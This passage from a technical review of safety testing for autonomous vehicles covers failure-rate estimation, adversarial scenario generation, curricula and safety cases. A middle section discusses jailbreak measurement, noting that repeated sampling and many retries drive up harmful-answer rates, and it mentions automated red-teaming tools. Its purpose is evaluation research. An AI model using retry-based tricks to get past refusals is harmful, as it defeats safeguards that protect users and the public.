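Arief and colleagues respond by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. A neural network learns from a first batch of tests to mark out a region that contains every failing case along with some safe ones, and importance sampling then estimates how often cases that arise in use fall inside it. A poor network makes the region too large and the bound too high, but the bound is still valid. This guarantee assumes, roughly, that making conditions worse never turns a failure into a pass. The driving systems that Li and colleagues tested sometimes passed a case and failed an easier version of it, so the assumption may well be false for real cars. *Importance Sampling for Statistical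 Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) instead derives error bounds that hold for a limited number of weighted tests. It also observes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the space where failures lie.

Estimating a failure rate is much slower than finding a failure because the estimate must cover every kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues' predictor reduced the number of runs far less for estimating the rate than for finding failures. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability took 11,000 driving runs with random sampling and 750 with the predictor, about 15 times fewer. For the humanoid, the predictor cut the number of runs by a factor of 34 for estimating the rate, compared with 3,100 for finding a single fall.

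Long runs cause a different problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its steps. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the variance of the estimate can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the tester shifts each of the 300 numbers in the five-second crosswalk run only slightly, so that the square of each weight averages 1.1 instead of 1, the square of the product averages 1.1³⁰⁰, or about 2.6 trillion. A few runs with enormous weights would then determine the estimate. Liu and Feng say that this is why most testing with importance sampling has been limited to short scenes with few road users.

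### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Liu and other researchers published a way around this, dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature* in 2023. It trains the other vehicles in a simulation to create dangerous situations for the car under test. An ordinary learning program adjusts those vehicles by averaging over every moment of driving, nearly all of which are uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful moments from the training data and keeps those that demand action, such as when a driver runs a red light.

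Liu and Feng had given the mathematical reason to expect this to work. If uneventful moments contribute nothing on average, leaving them out removes their noise without changing the average that the program learns from. Under an independence assumption, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of critical moments, so if one moment in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times smaller. They add that the data must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the program can also learn from dangerous moments that ended well.

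The researchers ran the method on two test tracks in Michigan, one urban and one highway, with real cars that reacted to virtual traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that the method can cut the required test miles by 99.99%, which would be a factor of 10,000, though the headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost.

### A licence test and a crash rate

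The Michigan group later combined a pass-or-fail test with a statistical estimate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent body should put every automated vehicle through both. They tried the assessment on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of the university's Mcity test site.

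The Driver Licensing Test covers 14 known situations, such as a vehicle cutting in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, which account for 71.5% of crashes of the relevant kind in local records. For each test case, the researchers calculate how hard the car must brake or accelerate to avoid a collision and compare this with what human drivers do. For cut-ins, they used 11,701 recorded examples. A case is low-risk if the braking it needs is common among human drivers and high-risk if fewer than 1% of them brake that hard. The test leaves out trivial and impossible cases and samples the dangerous regions more densely. The risk rating and the removal of impossible cases are very close to a curriculum's difficulty score and solvability check, though the list of cases doesn't adapt to the car. Each case runs three times, and a collision in any run fails the whole scenario.

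Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. (The paper's introduction gives eight, but its abstract and results table give six.) It stopped for pedestrians in all 50 crosswalk cases but hit them in 26 of 33 cases away from a crosswalk. In one of these, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres ahead, which the researchers rate as low-risk, but the car braked late and too gently.

Across all 14 scenarios, the car failed 224 of 723 cases, or 31%. That percentage is weak evidence of how often Autoware would crash, since the researchers chose the cases to cover each risk level rather than to match ordinary traffic.

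The Driving Intelligence Test provides a failure rate. The car drives laps of a route with intersections and roundabouts among simulated drivers, who occasionally fail to notice other vehicles, signs or lights. At each time step, the program estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make a dangerous manoeuvre and how likely that manoeuvre is to cause a crash. It selects the vehicle with the highest combined risk and multiplies the probability of its dangerous manoeuvres by 3,000, up to a ceiling of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere, while all other vehicles behave normally.

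If a manoeuvre gets the full boost and leads to a crash, the crash counts as about 1/3,000 of a crash. A lap's weight is a product of factors, most of which equal 1 because the program changes only one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. This keeps the weight from becoming extreme.

About 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours of computing, gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan average 3.00 crashes per million miles, so Autoware crashed about 1,000 times as often.

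There are several reasons to treat the figure with care:

- The researchers fed the car the true positions of everything around it, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by failing to see something. It also covers only one route, in daylight and fair weather.
- The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real 3.00. However, the researchers had set the drivers' rate of inattention to match those same crash records, so the agreement is largely built in.
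- The program judges which manoeuvres are dangerous from how a human driver would respond. A manoeuvre that is harmless to people but confuses this particular car gets no boost, and the test will meet it only as often as ordinary traffic does.
- The rate counts crashes and excludes laps on which the car got stuck. One such case, at a small roundabout, revealed a software fault that Autoware's developers then fixed.

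Autoware is also easy to measure because it crashes about once every 330 miles, often enough for plain simulated driving to give a usable rate too. A car as good as the average human driver would need a million crash-free miles of plain driving to show it, and the weighting could greatly reduce that mileage. But rarer failures are also easier to miss altogether, so the Autoware trial doesn't establish that the method would be as accurate for a much safer car.

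Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software at the Mcity track, where it passed all ten licensing cases they tried. They present this as a demonstration that the test works on a commercial car, and ten cases are too few to show more than that.

### Comparing two systems

Results from adaptive tests are hard to compare because each system is given different cases, and because a better search finds more failures in the same system. In the CART experiments, changing the model that wrote the tests greatly changed the measured failure rate.

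Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, trace a difference between two jailbreaks' success rates to how they were tested. Jailbreaks are tricks for getting a language model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. An earlier study reported that the first jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and the second on 31%. The study sampled one answer per request for the second jailbreak but 392 for the first, using 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and then kept the answer most likely to count as a success. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, 392 tries will produce at least one 98% of the time.

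When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the winning method on two Llama 2 models, the chance of success on any single try stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, so most of the method's apparent advantage came from repeated tries. They also sent plain harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to one of these models 50 times each and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

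The judge can distort a comparison even when the number of tries is the same. If a share α of answers is really harmful, the measured rate is

(share of harmful answers caught) × α + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly, yet the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. The rates differ because the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

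Giving every system the same search and the same budget removes the most obvious unfairness, but the size of the budget can still determine which system looks safer. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, A fails on 20% of requests and B on 5%. With 50 tries, A still fails on 20%, but B fails on 92%. B is therefore safer against a casual user but much worse against a persistent one. The same search may also suit one system better than another. After a software change, the ship-testing agent caused far fewer collisions until it had trained on the new version.

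Another option is to freeze a set of generated cases and run all of them on every system, so that the scores refer to the same tests, as in a fixed suite. But if the cases came from a search against system A, they were selected because A fails them, and A will look worse than an equally good rival. A fairer set takes the same number of cases from searches against each system. Even then, Yang and colleagues warn that libraries of cases generated with one agent frequently work poorly on agents with a different design, so a new system may score well only because nobody has searched for its particular failures. Developers can also tune their systems to the set once it is public.

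Differential search, which Lee and colleagues used to compare two aircraft systems, is good at showing engineers what changed. It is less practical for ranking many systems, since comparing ten would mean searching 45 pairs, each in both directions.

Weighted failure rates avoid much of this problem. In the Driving Intelligence Test, the traffic responds to each car, so two cars would meet different dangerous manoeuvres, but the weights adjust both results to estimate the failure rate in the same ordinary traffic. The estimates are comparable as long as neither search has missed an important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues used weighting to choose among the saved versions of their humanoid, most of which had never failed under random testing. The version they picked was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

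### When nobody knows how people will use the system

All of this assumes the tester knows p(x). For a crosswalk, someone can stand at the curb and count, but a chatbot developer has no such figures before release and so can't compute the weights. This is a serious objection to quoting a failure rate for a language model, and existing answers address only part of it.

Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small beta test, hoping that for many risks earlier questions resemble later ones. For each question, they measure the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then track how the highest of these chances rises as the number of questions grows, and extend the trend to the scale of full deployment. They also propose updating the forecast while the model is in use, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in what people ask.

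A developer can also report a separate failure rate for each kind of use without specifying how common each kind is. In the crossing example, the car fails 1% of hard crossings. If it moves to a district where hard crossings make up 5% of all crossings instead of 1%, their contribution to the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, which anyone can calculate without running a new test. A hospital and a homework service could use the same arithmetic to draw different conclusions from one set of chatbot tests. This method can't account for a kind of use that the tester never included, and it assumes that cases within each kind stay much the same.

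A language model's failure rate is also hard to estimate because people may change what they ask in response to a failure. Suppose a trick gets a harmful answer half the time, and one message in 100,000 uses it. The trick adds 0.0005 percentage points to the failure rate. If somebody posts it online and one message in 1,000 starts using it, it adds 0.05 percentage points, a hundred times as much, even though the model hasn't changed. A sample of earlier messages would not have predicted this increase.

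Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red teaming should not produce a measurement, because its value lies in showing that a failure exists. That seems right for deliberate attacks. An attacker chooses the input, so a developer learns more from knowing that a trick works, and how many tries it takes, than from knowing its average effect across all users' messages.

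## Combining the three kinds of test in an early deployment

A company that runs cars on a few streets and updates its software every few weeks has to decide which tests to run, in what order, and what to do with the failures. The table shows one arrangement, synthesized from the methods described so far.

| Step | What starts it | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | Every new version | A pass, or a block on release | The written pass rule |
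| Curriculum-generated tests | A pass on the fixed suite | The level at which failures begin | The program, with a tester checking solvability |
| AST or open-ended search | Two batches of curriculum tests in a row with no new kind of failure | Suspected failures near that level | The program |
| Confirmation | Any suspected failure | A verdict of real, spurious or undecided | An engineer who wrote neither the test nor the driving software |
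| Regression tests | A confirmed failure | New cases in the fixed suite | The engineer who confirmed it |
| Log review | Every month, and after any incident | A corrected disturbance model | The team that operates the cars |

In the earlier crosswalk example, the car passed every run at 30 metres and failed at 20 metres when the pedestrian wore dark clothes at night. The search would start just beyond the distance at which the car begins to fail, at perhaps 26 metres. If it started at 15 metres, it would mostly rediscover the known fault, while at 40 metres a collision would need a long series of unlikely disturbances that the search might never find.

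The team should write the triggers down as numbers before testing starts, because under pressure to release it can easily find a reason to stop. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses such a rule for a simulated robot that steers between obstacles. If the robot completes a scenario in 45 or fewer of 50 runs, hits obstacles more than 24 times, or reaches less than 75% of its targets on average, a language model writes similar scenarios; otherwise it writes something new. For tests of driving systems, *WM-Cov* (2026) bases its stopping rule on how fast coverage is growing, whether valid failures are still turning up, and how uncertain the results are. It also counts duplicates and simulator faults separately.

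Testers use the operating logs to correct the probabilities that AST relies on. Suppose the disturbance model assumes that one pedestrian in 1,000 stops in the lane, but the logs show 12 in 4,000 crossings, or three in 1,000. Every run that includes such a stop becomes three times as likely. The score of a failure involving one of these stops rises from 0.00002 to 0.00006, which makes it more urgent than a sensor failure with a score of 0.00004.

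The logs also have gaps. If nobody ran across in 4,000 crossings, the true share of pedestrians who run could still be as high as three in 4,000, so the team shouldn't set it to zero. A car that fails to detect people in dark clothes will also leave them out of its logs, and the corrected model would then underestimate how often the most dangerous encounters occur. An independent camera at a few crossings would help catch this error.

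### Confirming a failure and keeping it

The engineer first replays the run to check that it fails again, then makes small changes to see whether the failure depends on an exact coincidence. A second simulator provides another check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes methods that take tests found in one simulator and rerun them in another. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be an artifact of that simulator, or the other may be too crude to reproduce a real failure. The verdict should stay "undecided" until someone finds out which. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the second simulator is a person who reads the answer without knowing how the automatic judge rated it.

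An exact replay of the run makes a poor regression test. If the next version brakes a tenth of a second earlier, the recorded pedestrian may step out at a moment that no longer triggers the fault, and the car will pass even though the fault remains. A group of variants is harder to pass by luck, but each variant has to test the same fault.

In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a tool to produce such groups from failures of the open-source driving system Autoware. A language model first describes the mechanism of the failure, such as a vehicle partly blocking the car's route and the car not slowing down. It then proposes variations in the weather, the route or the other road users that should preserve the mechanism. A conventional program turns these proposals into test cases and runs them, and people review the results.

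The review is necessary because a variant can fail for a different reason than the original. In one example, the car originally collided with a vehicle in its path, but the model, given only the failure's label, produced a case in which the car ran a red light. Cao and colleagues therefore keep a variant only if the same mechanism leads to a compatible failure. They separately record cases where the dangerous interaction recurs but the failure is weaker.

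Compared with a language model working alone, the tool raised the share of variants that strictly preserved the mechanism by 6.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. When weaker cases were included, the gain was 10.6 points and statistically significant. The improvement is modest, and people still have to check the variants.

Regression tests also become less informative as the system changes. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming system that OpenAI uses on its models, reports that attacks found against one model don't always work on another. As in the ship tests, passing every regression test can't replace a new search.

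The suite also grows. With ten variants per failure and three runs of each, fifty confirmed failures add 1,500 test runs for every version. The company will eventually have to retire some variants, but it should keep at least one for every mechanism.

### Training on the failures

A developer who has found failures will want to train the system on them. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this with driving programs. A generator takes a recorded traffic scene, picks the few vehicles best placed to cause trouble for the tested car, and steers them towards a collision, with a penalty for moving unlike real traffic. The driving program trains on the resulting scenes, and the generator looks for new weaknesses. The setting for how aggressively the other vehicles behave rises each round, which makes the process a curriculum.

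As a test generator, it caused collisions in 60.3% of runs on one set of recorded scenes, compared with 51.3% for the best competing method. On a second set, the figures were 78.6% and 57.1%. Guo and colleagues then used the generated scenes to retrain a simple rule-based driver. In the scenes used for tuning, its failures fell by 100% at the level of aggression it had trained on. On separate scenes, they fell by only 30% to 37.5%.

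A company reporting the first figure would have claimed that it had eliminated a problem when more than 60% of it remained. Training on a test changes the system's behaviour in that test more than anywhere else, so the result no longer represents untested cases. At the higher level of aggression, failures in the tuning scenes fell by 43%, much closer to the result on separate scenes.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, looked more closely at which failures are worth training on. They used 480 recorded traffic scenes, 382 for training and 98 for testing. Their first step was to adjust a scenario generator so that it produced fewer unsolvable cases, using the choices of a rule-based driver that knows where every other vehicle will go. The number of unsolvable scenarios fell from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000, and the typical time to collision hardly changed.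 (Solvable here means solvable with perfect foresight, so some of the remaining cases may still be impossible for a real car.)

They also trained a neural network to predict whether the current version of the driver would succeed in a given scenario. They then used scenarios with a high predicted chance of failure more often in training. The table compares this method with the alternatives.

| Training scenarios and how the program picked them | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps to get crashes below 16% in normal traffic |
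|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic, at random | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached in 1 million |
| Generated, unfiltered, at random | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,002 |
| Generated, solvable, at random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 692,842 |
| Generated, solvable, by a fixed difficulty score | 14.7% | 35.5% | 876,497 |
| Generated, solvable, by past results | 14.9% | 35.0% | 913,249 |
| Generated, solvable, by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,274 |

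The full method needed 40.6% fewer steps than training on the unfiltered scenarios, and much of that reduction came from removing the unsolvable cases. The final crash rates varied by about two percentage points between training runs, so the gain from better selection is less certain than it appears in the table. *CurricuVLM* (2025), another system that trains drivers on generated dangers, reports 14.6% more crashes in dangerous test scenarios without its curriculum.

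To measure safety reliably, a developer has to withhold some tests from training. The simplest method is to reserve some random seeds so that the generator produces new cases for the final test. This detects a system that has memorised particular cases, but not one that has learned patterns that recur across the generator's cases.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the second problem with two generators, CAT and one based on hand-written rules. A driver trained on CAT's scenarios collided in 29.8% of new scenarios from CAT and 38.9% of those from the rules. A driver trained on the rule-based scenarios collided in 34.8% of CAT's and 29.3% of the rule-based ones. Whichever generator a tester used, the driver trained on it would look like the safer of these two. A third driver, trained with the researchers'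 own generator, SAGE, collided in 30.7% of CAT's scenarios and 33.4% of the rule-based ones. These are the most trustworthy figures for any of the specially trained drivers, because both test generators were new to it.

In the arrangement above, the company could assign each failure to either training or testing as soon as the engineer confirms it. All variants of a failure have to go into the same set, or the test will contain near-copies of the training cases. If the company reserves ten of its fifty failures for testing and a new version passes all ten, the system could still be failing on about a quarter of failures like these, by the exact form of the 3/n bound. That is weak evidence, but it is better than a perfect score on the forty failures used for training. Once engineers have studied and fixed a reserved failure, it becomes a training case and the company needs a new one for testing.

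### Spending 10,000 runs at the crosswalk

Suppose the company can do 10,000 five-second runs for each version. It sets aside 300 for the fixed suite (100 cases, three runs each), 600 for crossings drawn at random as they would occur in use, and 100 for confirming failures. That leaves 9,000 to divide between the curriculum and the search.

The curriculum has the same four levels as before, from 40 metres to 15, each with 15 combinations of lighting, clothing and parked vehicles, for a total of 60. A search takes about 900 runs. This figure comes from Koren and colleagues, whose ordinary search needed 44,800 steps to find a collision, at 50 steps per run.

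One plan divides the 9,000 runs evenly. The other runs the curriculum in batches of 600, with ten runs per combination, and moves to search after two batches in a row find no new kind of failure. If the first batch finds the problem with dark clothes and the next two find nothing new, the curriculum ends after 1,800 runs.

| | Even split | Early move to search |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum runs | 4,500 | 1,800 |
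| Runs per combination | 75 | 30 |
| Chance of missing a combination that the car fails 4% of the time | 5% | 29% |
| Search runs | 4,500 | 7,200 |
| Number of searches | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of at least one new failure, if each search has a 20% chance | 67% | 83% |

With the early move, testers learn less about the easier levels. Some driving systems fail easy cases after passing harder ones, and the early move makes the plan about six times as likely to miss such a weak spot. With the even split, testers run three fewer searches and miss the failures that need an unusual sequence of events.

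The early move seems better for a minor update, since earlier versions have already covered the easy levels. After a change to the car's main neural network, which could have lost old abilities, the even split is safer. Within the search, the company faces a similar choice between promising areas and new ones. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) notes that too much weight on exploration slows the method but protects coverage, while too much weight on promising areas can trap it in one of them.

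Koren and colleagues tested a simple program with a known defect, so a search could take far more runs for a better car. If each search took 2,000 runs, as in the aircraft study, one plan would allow two searches and the other three. Neither plan could establish that the car is safe, since even 10,000 random crossings without a failure would leave an upper bound on the failure rate that is far too high for a busy street.

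### Is the curriculum worth its runs?

The strongest argument for skipping the curriculum is that an adaptive search already finds the hard cases without one. The car is frozen, so it can't learn from easier tests, and each run at 40 metres leaves one fewer for the search. Using all 9,000 runs for search would allow ten searches and, on the same assumption, give an 89% chance of finding a new failure.

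The evidence also favours skipping fixed difficulty orders. In the experiments by Mei and colleagues, picking scenarios by a fixed difficulty score was slower than picking them at random. *ActiveSaddler* (2026) found similar results when it used failed tasks to improve the software around a language-model agent. On one benchmark, the success rate was 55.4% with random order, 55.7% and 55.9% with two difficulty-based orders, and 59.8% with adaptively chosen tasks. Both studies are about improving a system, not testing a frozen one, but they give no reason to expect a fixed order to work better in testing.

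A search can also get good starting points without a difficulty score or reference systems. *From Particles to Perils* (2026) does this by spreading its starting situations as widely as possible. A search that starts from easy failures may miss other failures. Koren and colleagues accept this bias because they want to find a likely and instructive failure, but they say it could be a critical flaw when estimating the total probability of failure.

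A search needs some early success to learn from. Adaptive stress testing (AST) without a distance hint found no failures in some versions of the crosswalk scenario. In work on language models, *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that training directly against two strong models produced no successes. Starting with weaker models produced many, although a badly chosen first model left almost none.

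No published study appears to have compared the full staged arrangement with an adaptive search given equal resources. The nearest comparison is in *From Conflicts to Collisions* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the driving system Baidu Apollo in two stages. The first stage looks for conflicts, in which two vehicles reach the same place within three seconds of each other, and the second tries to turn those conflicts into collisions. In 1,600 search steps, the two stages found an average of 310 collisions of 11 types, compared with 197 collisions of 7 types without the first stage.

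This is good evidence for looking for a common, milder event first, but weaker evidence for a curriculum, because a conflict is not a failure and both stages adapt as they go. MOSAT, a rival tool with no conflict stage, found 9 types and reached its first collision sooner, so a well-designed direct search can perform nearly as well.

In the version of the crosswalk test with longer time steps, Koren and colleagues' two-stage search took 45,360 steps in total, slightly more than a direct search, or 40,830 if the second stage reused the network from the first. In every version with a direct comparison, the collisions found by the two-stage search were also more likely to occur than those found by the direct search. But the first stage used a cruder simulator, not easier cases.

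In the budget above, the curriculum takes the place of two searches. The remaining eight match the result of ten if better starting points raise each search's chance of success from 20% to a little over 24%. An early stop makes that small improvement plausible. The even split would need 36%, which is less plausible. A short curriculum that adapts to its results therefore looks worthwhile, but a long one in a fixed order doesn't. To guard against the bias, one or two of the eight searches could start from random situations instead of the boundary.

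Unlike a search, a curriculum also shows the company the conditions under which the car starts to fail. For example, it might show that the car stops for pedestrians at 30 metres but not always at 20 metres in the dark. An engineer can act on that result, and an operator can use it to set a speed limit at night.

### Four trade-offs

Adding every confirmed failure to the suite helps it catch old faults but makes scores harder to compare between versions. A score of 97% this month may be no worse than 99% last month if the suite has grown harder. The company can avoid most of this problem by freezing the original cases and reporting their score separately from the regression tests' score, though it then has to pay for both sets of runs.

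The most severe tests tend to be the least realistic. SAGE, the generator built by Nie and colleagues, lets the tester adjust the balance between realism and aggression without retraining it. Against a car that replays a recorded drive and never reacts, 16% of scenarios end in a collision at the realistic end and 76% at the aggressive end, while the penalty for unnatural behaviour rises about fourfold. Against a driver that reacts, the collision rate rises from 11% to 28%. Guo and colleagues observed a similar effect when they removed the part of their generator that keeps traffic physically plausible and lawful. Collisions rose from 51% of runs to 88%, and the average impact speed rose from about 2 metres per second to 17. A company might use aggressive tests to look for design faults, but it should base a decision to delay release on realistic ones.

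Automation makes tests easier to write but leaves more for people to check. In the robot study by Hodge and colleagues, a language model describes every scenario, and these descriptions become part of the safety evidence. According to the description of one of the three worst-scoring scenarios, having fewer obstacles near the start improves reliability and reduces the crash count, but the robot hit obstacles 89 times in 50 runs. Anyone who read only the description would have been misled. If a review takes 15 minutes, 100 suspected failures take 25 hours of an engineer's time, so the company also needs to budget for reviewers.

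More testing also delays the release. At DriveSim's speed of about 9 seconds per step, 10,000 runs of 50 steps would take one machine 51 days, or 50 machines about a day. The 300 runs of the fixed suite would take one machine a day and a half. A company could release a small repair after only the fixed suite and continue the search while few cars are deployed. People on the streets where those cars drive would bear the risk in the meantime, which is hard to justify for anything larger than a repair. The whole sequence should finish before the company adds new streets or more cars.

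### What a safety case can use

Current standards for autonomous systems call for generated tests. Hodge and colleagues describe how three sets of guidance treat them. ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle has broken, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. It requires developers to identify the conditions that trigger a hazard, verify the known scenarios, and look for unknown ones with methods such as simulation. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, requires artificial edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model. SACE, an eight-stage method for assuring autonomous systems, encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it.

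The staged arrangement fits the ISO 21448 categories fairly well. The search turns an unknown hazard into a known one, a repair makes it safe, and the regression tests check that it stays safe. Hodge and colleagues connect each scenario file and its results to a specific claim in the safety case, such as that the robot avoids obstacles. In their trial, each method of generating tests produced 512 scenarios, and the robot ran each one 50 times. It completed 82.0% and 79.6% of its runs in two sets of random scenarios, and a smaller share in the language models' scenarios. The records show that the developers searched for hazards systematically and what the search found, but don't give a failure rate.

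According to Hodge and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what a developer must achieve but not how to verify or measure it in practice. It therefore gives an assessor no set number of clean generated tests that would be enough. Simulation alone is not enough under the EU rules described earlier, and it remains unclear how much weight regulators would give to a curriculum's results.

An assessor should at least be able to repeat the work, so the file should include the generator's version and random seeds, the reference systems used to score difficulty, and the stopping rule as written before testing began. It should also list the searches that found nothing and the suspected failures that the engineer rejected, with the reasons for each rejection, because a developer could most easily make its record look better by calling real failures spurious.
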